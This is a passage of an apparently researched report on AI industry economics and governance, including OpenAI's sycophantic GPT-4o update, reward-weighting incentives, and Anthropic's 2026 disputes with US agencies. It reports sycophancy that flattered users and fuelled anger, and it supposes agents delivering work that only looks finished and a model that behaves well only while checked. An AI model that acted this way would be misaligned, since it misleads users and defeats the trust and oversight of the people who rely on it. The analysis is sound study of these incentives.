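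| A US government project | Would need to build or take over data centres | $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants, 2013–2024 | Governments in the US and Canada hired nine new AI doctorates in 2024 |
| An international laboratory | None yet | Britain, Germany and France awarded $2.4 billion in AI contracts, 2013–2024 | Would have to recruit from companies and universities |
| Small firms | Mostly rented | Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in 2025 | Small teams, often led by people from the large developers |

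US companies are by far the most likely to build advanced AI, though only a few of them are in contention. OpenAI released 19 of the notable models of 2025 and Google released 12. Google is in the strongest financial position because it designs its own AI chips, owns its data centres and earns large profits from other businesses. One US weakness is the supply of AI researchers and developers. The number moving to the country has fallen 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI.

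Chinese companies are the nearest challengers. They released 30 notable models in 2025, against 50 from the United States, and their best models trail the leading American ones by some months. Private investment understates their resources because the Chinese state also invests in companies through guidance funds. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, or nearly $8 billion a year on average. Even with that added to private investment, the total is less than a tenth of the American figure. In March 2025 China announced a further $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

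Chinese developers have partly made up for this by training more cheaply. Training DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, caused about 600 tons of carbon emissions, compared with about 8,900 for Meta's Llama 3.1, released the same year. Emissions also depend on how the electricity is generated, so the ratio is only a rough guide to cost.

A government could afford to compete with AI companies. Borsato and Llerena (2024), in *The US university-industry link in the R&D of AI*, calculate that US federal spending on research and development of all kinds averaged about $166 billion a year between 2007 and 2022. OpenAI's compute bill for 2025 would have been a tenth of that. A government would have more trouble finding staff, since nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model works for a company. If it wanted to move quickly, it would do better to contract with the existing developers, or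 take control of one, than to start a new laboratory.

The US government has so far been mainly a buyer. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* reports that federal agencies have committed $7.2 billion under AI contracts, up from $675 million in 2024, and that the contracts could be worth $91.8 billion if used in full. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of that potential value, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. The military is again spending on AI, with more money than Licklider and Kahn ever had, but companies with many other customers now do most of the research.

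Supporters of an international laboratory often take CERN, the European particle physics centre, as their model. Ahmed and colleagues suggested in 2023 that countries too small to keep up alone might pool their resources. Public funding would have to grow enormously. The AI contracts that Britain, Germany and France awarded over twelve years were worth about a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Member governments would also have to agree on who controls the models and obtain chips that companies are already waiting to buy.

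The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes almost all advanced AI chips. This gives governments some power over who can build advanced AI, even if they never build it themselves. A state that controls exports of these chips, or of the machines that make them, can slow a rival's developers.

Small firms can raise large sums on the reputation of their founders, as Hinton did. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI after leaving Google, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The firm intends to build a safe superintelligence without selling other products first, which would spare it some of the commercial pressure on its rivals. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the firm had raised $3 billion. He argued that it has less of a disadvantage in research compute than it seems, because large companies use much of their compute to serve customers.

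The spending figures partly support his argument. About half of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending went to research and development, but that half was still around $8 billion, well over twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. A small firm would therefore need a much better method as well as good researchers, and would have to keep that method from spreading to companies that could apply it at greater scale.

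Efficient training narrows the gap with companies but doesn't close it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, built a version of its Olmo model with about 32 billion weights, while Grok 4 has an estimated 3 trillion. Stanford HAI describes the two models' performance as comparable on several benchmarks, but on the one it charts, a school mathematics contest, Olmo scored 78 percent and Grok 4 scored 93 percent.

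### Whether the shift narrows research

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) argued that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing and may have begun to shrink. It found that company researchers specialised in deep learning, which uses a great deal of data and compute to train large neural networks. They gave less attention to other methods, health applications and the effects of AI on society.

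Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who became president of the messaging service Signal, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that AI's successes after 2012 owed less to new ideas than to data and compute that a few companies already held. Academics who want to work at the frontier must ask those companies for access, which gives them a reason to avoid offending the companies. She compared this to the US military's influence over science during the Cold War.

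Research may have narrowed because one approach worked. If the field had spread its effort evenly in 2012, it would have kept funding many methods that neural networks were about to overtake. Companies have also been more patient than some observers expected. In 2018 Axios' *A power shift in AI funding may hobble the U.S* quoted policy analyst Will Carter, who warned that private funders usually want results in about three years and would favour quick applications of existing ideas. But Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, the year before, and investors have since paid for years of losses.

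This reply does not fully answer Klinger and colleagues. Neural networks were out of favour for years. If deep learning has a flaw that makes very capable systems hard to control, the alternative may now be similarly neglected, and the companies have little commercial reason to look for it.

Borsato and Llerena, economists at the University of Strasbourg, argue that close ties between universities and industry were normal in the United States before the Second World War. The chemical company Du Pont paid for fellowships in chemical engineering at the University of Delaware, and the telephone company AT&T did the same for electrical engineering at MIT. The University of Akron trained chemists for the local rubber industry. Large firms did most industrial research, as they do in AI now, and protected it with patents. Borsato and Llerena consider the period from 1945 to the 1980s unusual, because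 federal money let universities depend less on business. They think universities are returning to an older role, teaching basic science to the people who will do research in companies.

Their history shows that commercial influence is neither new nor always harmful, but it does not resolve much of the worry about AI. They say they have no evidence against the claims that research is narrowing or that scientists outside elite universities are losing out. They argue that serving industry has long been part of a university's job. They also suggest that universities may rely on companies because federal funding for AI is too small, but admit they have no data to test this.

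The old arrangement also made it easier for academics to examine companies' products independently, which matters for safety. A chemistry professor in 1930 could analyse a company's product in an ordinary laboratory. An academic who wants to examine a frontier model today usually depends on whatever access the developer allows, and could not afford to build a similar model for comparison. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* also describes the usual dangers of monopoly, including weaker competition in research.

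Industry's share of the witnesses who testified about AI to the US Congress also rose, from 13 percent in 2017 to 37 percent in 2025, while academics' share fell to 15 percent, Stanford HAI reports. Ahmed and colleagues wanted public money to pay for enough computing, data and talent for academics to audit the companies' models, or to build alternatives where the market would not, but they did not ask for universities to regain any particular share of AI research.

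## What customers pay AI to do, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers that spend billions of dollars on compute need products that people will use and pay for. In April 2025 OpenAI retrained the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, partly on what users had said they liked, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI published two accounts of the mistake and reporters later interviewed its employees, so outsiders can follow how customers' approval changed a model's behaviour.

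### How the update went wrong

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI wanted the update to make the model's personality more intuitive, but the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its second and more detailed account of the update, adds that the model fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

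After pre-training, OpenAI trains a model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The criteria include whether an answer is correct, is safe, and follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

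For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed the model's memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The new model did well in most tests. OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries a new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe one candidate version, known internally as HH, in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back each day.

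OpenAI says some human testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise users. Three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for the problem, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

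OpenAI released HH anyway because the users who tried it had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and complaints came quickly. When one user mockingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

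In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the second, it said it would add sycophancy tests and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good.

GPT-4o remained sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI had returned to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. HH, the withdrawn version, was so absurd that users noticed within two days. The milder March version remained the default for months.

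Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases involve several versions of the chatbot, and we cannot tell from them how many of the crises it caused. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which outside psychiatrists judged safer but some users found cold. By October the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

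### Why approval is a poor stand-in for value

OpenAI wanted helpful answers, but an algorithm can only be trained toward something measurable. Ratings are a reasonable stand-in for helpfulness, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. When training pushes hard on ratings, though, it produces answers that raise them without being more helpful, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

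An example with invented numbers shows how the drift happens. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank, a warm or a flattering answer. One signal scores usefulness out of 10 and another scores user approval. The developer gives approval a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

reward = (1 − *w*) × usefulness + *w* × approval

| Answer | Usefulness | Approval | Reward at *w* = 0.2 | Reward at *w* = 0.4 | Reward at *w* = 0.7 |
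|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 5 | **7.4** | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Warm | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | **7.0** | 7.0 |
| Flattering | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 5.4 | **7.2** |

As the weight on approval rises, training favours the frank answer, then the warm one, then the flattering one. Each change raises approval by two points, but the first lowers usefulness by one point and the second by four. A developer tracking only approval would see two equal improvements.

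OpenAI's A/B test measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it shared much of the bias of the new training signal. The hands-on testers gave more independent evidence, but OpenAI overruled them because it gave more weight to the test's numbers than to their impressions.

Long-term measures help with some of this, because people rate an answer within seconds but may take months to discover that their business plan was bad. But a person who comes back every day may be dependent rather than well served. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more, but in either case a company that judged success by daily visits would overestimate how well it served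 them.

### Whether markets favour AI that replaces workers

What employers want from AI also affects people who never chose to use it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that markets produce too much AI that replaces workers and too little that gives them new tasks. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give reasons why an employer might buy the wrong kind.

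Their main premise is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, often because a firm depends on what they know. Suppose such a worker costs $30 an hour and could earn $20 in another job, while software can do the work for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by switching and the worker loses $10, so together they are $5 worse off. The firm buys the software even though total output falls. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target such jobs for automation.

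They add that US taxes fall more heavily on hiring than on software, and that AI companies are already organised around selling automation. They also blame the field's devotion to AGI, which by their definition would replace most of what workers do. But they concede that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes to automation, and their claim that most of it does is an informal judgement.

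*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) focuses more on power. Its title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson starts from the premise that people can demand a share of what they produce as long as nobody can produce it without them. Much of the knowledge a business needs is in its employees' heads, where no one else can own it. A machine that imitates them puts that knowledge into something a company can own and copy. The government could still tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but workers would have little leverage if the owners later wanted to stop paying.

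He also thinks imitating human work creates less value than it appears to. If engineers had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but they would still have had clay pots and bloodletting rather than modern medicine. Most of the gains since then came from new goods and services. Firms still favour imitation because using a machine for an existing task is easier than redesigning the business, and researchers favour it because humans have already shown that the task is possible.

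*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds a reason that doesn't depend on concern for workers. In its model, laid-off workers spend less, and other firms bear most of the lost sales. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group, and better AI makes the problem worse.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reply in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's skill can open a job to many others. London taxi drivers traditionally spent three or four years memorising the city's streets. Digital maps made that skill nearly worthless and taxi drivers' wages fell, but millions of other drivers who didn't know the streets could now do the work.

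Their model describes a job with two tasks, only one of which needs a scarce skill. With numbers chosen for illustration, a skilled worker does both tasks in a two-hour shift, produces one unit of output and is paid up to 1. Everyone else earns 0.6 in other work. AI then takes over the skilled task. Splitting the job loses 40 percent of output per hour, and the AI costs 30 percent of what is left, so anyone who spends both hours on the remaining task brings in:

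2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.84

If employers competing for workers pass all of this on as wages, the skilled worker's pay falls from 1 to 0.84 and everyone else's rises from 0.6 to 0.84. Workers as a group gain if enough of them started at the lower wage. The result also requires that people keep the second task, which doesn't happen with a driverless car because it takes over both.

Gans later objected that "pro-worker" AI is badly defined. Experts are paid well because their expertise is scarce, so a tool that spreads it helps some workers and hurts others. Universal schooling likewise reduced the advantage of people who could already read, but nobody calls it anti-worker. He wants economists to show what the market is mispricing before they ask governments to promote one kind of AI. The $30 worker is a fair answer to that demand in principle, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

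Customers use AI in more mixed ways than either side's theory predicts. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product being studied. Anthropic (2026) found that in February 2026 collaborative use of its model, Claude, had risen slightly, both in its own app and among businesses that build on Claude. Anthropic (2026) later surveyed about 9,700 users and found that those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The respondents had chosen to use Claude and to answer the survey, so the results provide little evidence about workers whose employers made the choice.

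Employers seem to be cutting jobs mainly by not filling them. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical posts now make up a smaller share of the company's hiring. That is a poor sign for Agrawal and colleagues' hope that AI will open jobs to less experienced people.

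### What subscriptions, advertising and agents reward

A subscriber usually pays the same fee for ten questions a month or several hundred. Long conversations use compute without bringing in more revenue, so the developer mainly wants the subscriber to renew. People renew because they find a product useful, but also because they have grown attached to it. OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back after the launch of GPT-5 because some paying users preferred its warmth. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, half a year after first trying to retire it. By then, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. The Decoder reported that more than 20,000 people signed petitions against the removal.

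Advertising makes users' attention valuable, because every extra conversation is another place to put an advertisement. It also pays for access for people who can't afford a subscription. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for US users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers and that it would not optimise for time spent in the app. But OpenAI could keep both promises and still gain from getting people to return more often, which was the target it had set its staff a few months earlier. Anthropic said in February that it would keep Claude free of advertisements, partly because the most helpful conversation may be a short one.

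Businesses that use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, pay for finished work. They can check whether software runs or a contract contains the right terms, so flattery is worth much less to them. But they can check only so much. In August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Customers who read only a sample reward work that looks finished, even when it isn't.

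Personal agents combine these incentives. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the user's connected accounts. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, offers a rival called Muse. Its chief executive told investors and the press in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. A developer could earn more if its agent favoured sellers who paid the company. The user, seeing only the completed purchase, might never learn about a better offer.

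### How far customers pay for safety

Customers also pay for reliability and obedience, and alignment research helps to supply both. A company will not give an agent access to its accounts if the agent ignores instructions or invents figures. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a tool that assists an expert can make mistakes and still be useful, while one meant to work alone has to be nearly flawless. The more a developer wants to sell automation, the more it has to spend on making its models dependable. Training on human ratings, which began partly as alignment research, helped turn programs that only continued a text into assistants that people would buy. Commercial demand can fund this work on a larger scale than any charity could.

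The GPT-4o case partly supports this argument. Users complained, the press reported on the problem, and OpenAI withdrew the update in less than a week. By November 2025 the company also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, which gave it a financial reason to protect vulnerable users.

Customer pressure works best on faults that customers notice, dislike and can trace to the product. A developer whose agent deletes a client's files will lose that client. Customers press developers much less about faults they enjoy, as GPT-4o's admirers did, or about harm to other people. Criminals planning cyberattacks want reliable, obedient models as much as honest businesses do, so making models more obedient can increase the danger of misuse.

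Customers would also have trouble detecting a model that behaves well only while someone is checking. Like a safe model, it would complete its tasks, follow instructions and earn good reviews. Over time, customers would give it access to more accounts and check its work less often.

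## Governments as customers and regulators in 2026

Governments buy AI, but unlike other customers, they can also punish a supplier that refuses their terms or stop it from selling to anyone else. In February 2026, the US government cut off Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use, and in June it suspended access to the company's most advanced models.

### From bans on military use to military contracts

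OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, a defence company, on systems for countering drones. Meta's terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, also banned military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors.

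In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's software to analyse drone footage. Google then promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI.

Anthropic loosened its terms in steps. In June 2024 it began letting selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

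In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Anthropic's contract ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 1.5 percent of what the company spent on compute in 2025. The Pentagon therefore had much less financial leverage over these developers than ARPA had over the university laboratories of the 1960s.

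### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, discussed adding Anthropic's Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military staff. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts.

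Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits on different grounds. He thought current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on principle. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not rule out the surveillance he feared.

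Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Officials objected to letting a supplier decide the matter. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

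Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

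The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth also barred any company that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

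Michael had argued for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and he complained of the company's hostility in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

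Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage Claude in this way. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or read what users type. This lack of access also made the two disputed limits weak. They existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the military used Claude.

### Two courts, two answers

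Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under the older law, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

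On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The majority read the second law, from 2018, as covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each version's behaviour through training. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on regulation.

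Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law targeted deception and subversion, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

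The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models before the appeals ended. In September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of its classified work had moved off them, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Officers had begun using models from OpenAI and xAI instead. Michael also said that relying on a single company's model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

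Anthropic stood to lose much more from its other business than from the contract. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Lin later blocked the broadest measures, but a developer considering a similar refusal would still have to weigh that risk.

### How OpenAI and other rivals responded

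An official had told Axios in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI were all more willing than Anthropic to work with the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said it too had red lines. These ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*.

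OpenAI planned to enforce these limits partly by technical means. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, it said it would provide its models only through the cloud, where it could run and update its own filters. It would not install the models on devices in the field, where they might control weapons. That gives OpenAI a better chance of detecting a breach than Anthropic had under its contract.

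The contract's wording drew immediate criticism. The news site Transformer, in *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, called the claim that the deal prevented mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best". Townhall reported that almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. In early March, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced an amendment that explicitly prohibited domestic surveillance of people in the United States, including through purchased personal data, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI adds new guardrails to Pentagon deal after US surveillance backlash*. The amendment addressed the gap in the law that Amodei had described, and suggests that the Pentagon was willing to accept some written limits.

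The filters are also negotiable. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase and that the document was an early draft. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon says no current contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

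### The 18-day suspension of Fable and Mythos

Federal agencies kept working with Anthropic while they fought it in court. In April the company began offering Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, for defensive work, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had started using it. In June the government was concerned that people could get around the safety controls on Anthropic's newest models.

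On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence, so the department did not have to publish a general rule first.

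Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying with a US order about foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they also needed ways to check their users' nationality.

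The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the stated concern was methods of bypassing the models' safety controls. Export law is poorly suited to that problem, because Americans can use the same methods as foreigners. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

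The department first authorised release to specific trusted partners. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model or give foreigners in the United States access to it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The suspension had lasted 18 days.

The government wanted fewer limits on Claude in February and stronger safeguards in June. These positions are compatible, since a state may want few restrictions on its own forces and tight ones on everyone else. But a developer's safety policy can't guarantee either outcome. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from buying frontier models elsewhere, and the Commerce Department halted a release that Anthropic had judged safe enough. The June order shows that a government can act within a day, even without a law written for AI safety,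 but it did not stop Anthropic from training more models.

### Laws that turn safety frameworks into duties

An emergency order deals with one company at a time. Several laws now place standing duties on all large frontier developers.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

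New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. The act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and places similar duties on large frontier developers. It adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, which no other state had required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Under the other two laws, outsiders rely more on a company's own account of whether it kept its promises.

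The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter commits signatories to write a safety framework, define in advance which risks they will accept, and send regulators a report on each model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign, but both must still obey the Act.

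The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. At OpenAI's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum European fine would be about $1.2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

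A law's effect depends on more than the size of its fine. Employees, journalists and investors can also hold a company to its published framework. But a company that knows its promises are enforceable has a reason to make them vague, and the state laws do little to prevent this because they set no maximum level of risk.

Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three main proposals. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

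| Proposal | Main difference | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before release of an advanced model | Proposal, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable when models cause unintended harm to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

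Anthropic had circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published in October. That draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The court requirement would protect developers from another sudden order like the one in June, but it would also make the government prove its case while the developer holds most of the evidence.

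Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), this made strong AI legislation much more likely, but any bill would need President Trump's signature. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would then take 18 months to start.

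## Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind builds Gemini, Google's family of frontier models. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the laboratory in London in 2010 as an independent company, DeepMind, with the stated aim of building AGI. Its safety plan consists of a long technical paper from 2025 and a safety framework that Google has revised three times. Under both, people inside Google make the final decisions, which the founders spent years trying to prevent.

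### The sale and the ethics board

DeepMind needed money and computing power. Google had outbid it for Hinton's company in 2012, and in 2014 Google bought DeepMind for $600 million, according to Analytics India Magazine. Hassabis has since said he sold mainly to reach AGI sooner, because Google had the computers and he could stop spending his time raising money.

The founders wanted protection in return. 9to5Google, drawing on an article in the magazine *1843*, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the sale. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The board's membership was secret, but all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

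Few subsidiaries have such a formal power, but it would matter only once somebody decided that a system counted as AGI, and people can argue about that for a long time. Until then, DeepMind depended on Google, which covered its large losses.

### The talks over independence and the merger with Google Brain

The founders went on to seek a firmer arrangement. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a proposal to give DeepMind the legal structure of a non-profit. The founders' reasoning was that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. They also suggested a partial spin-out, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*

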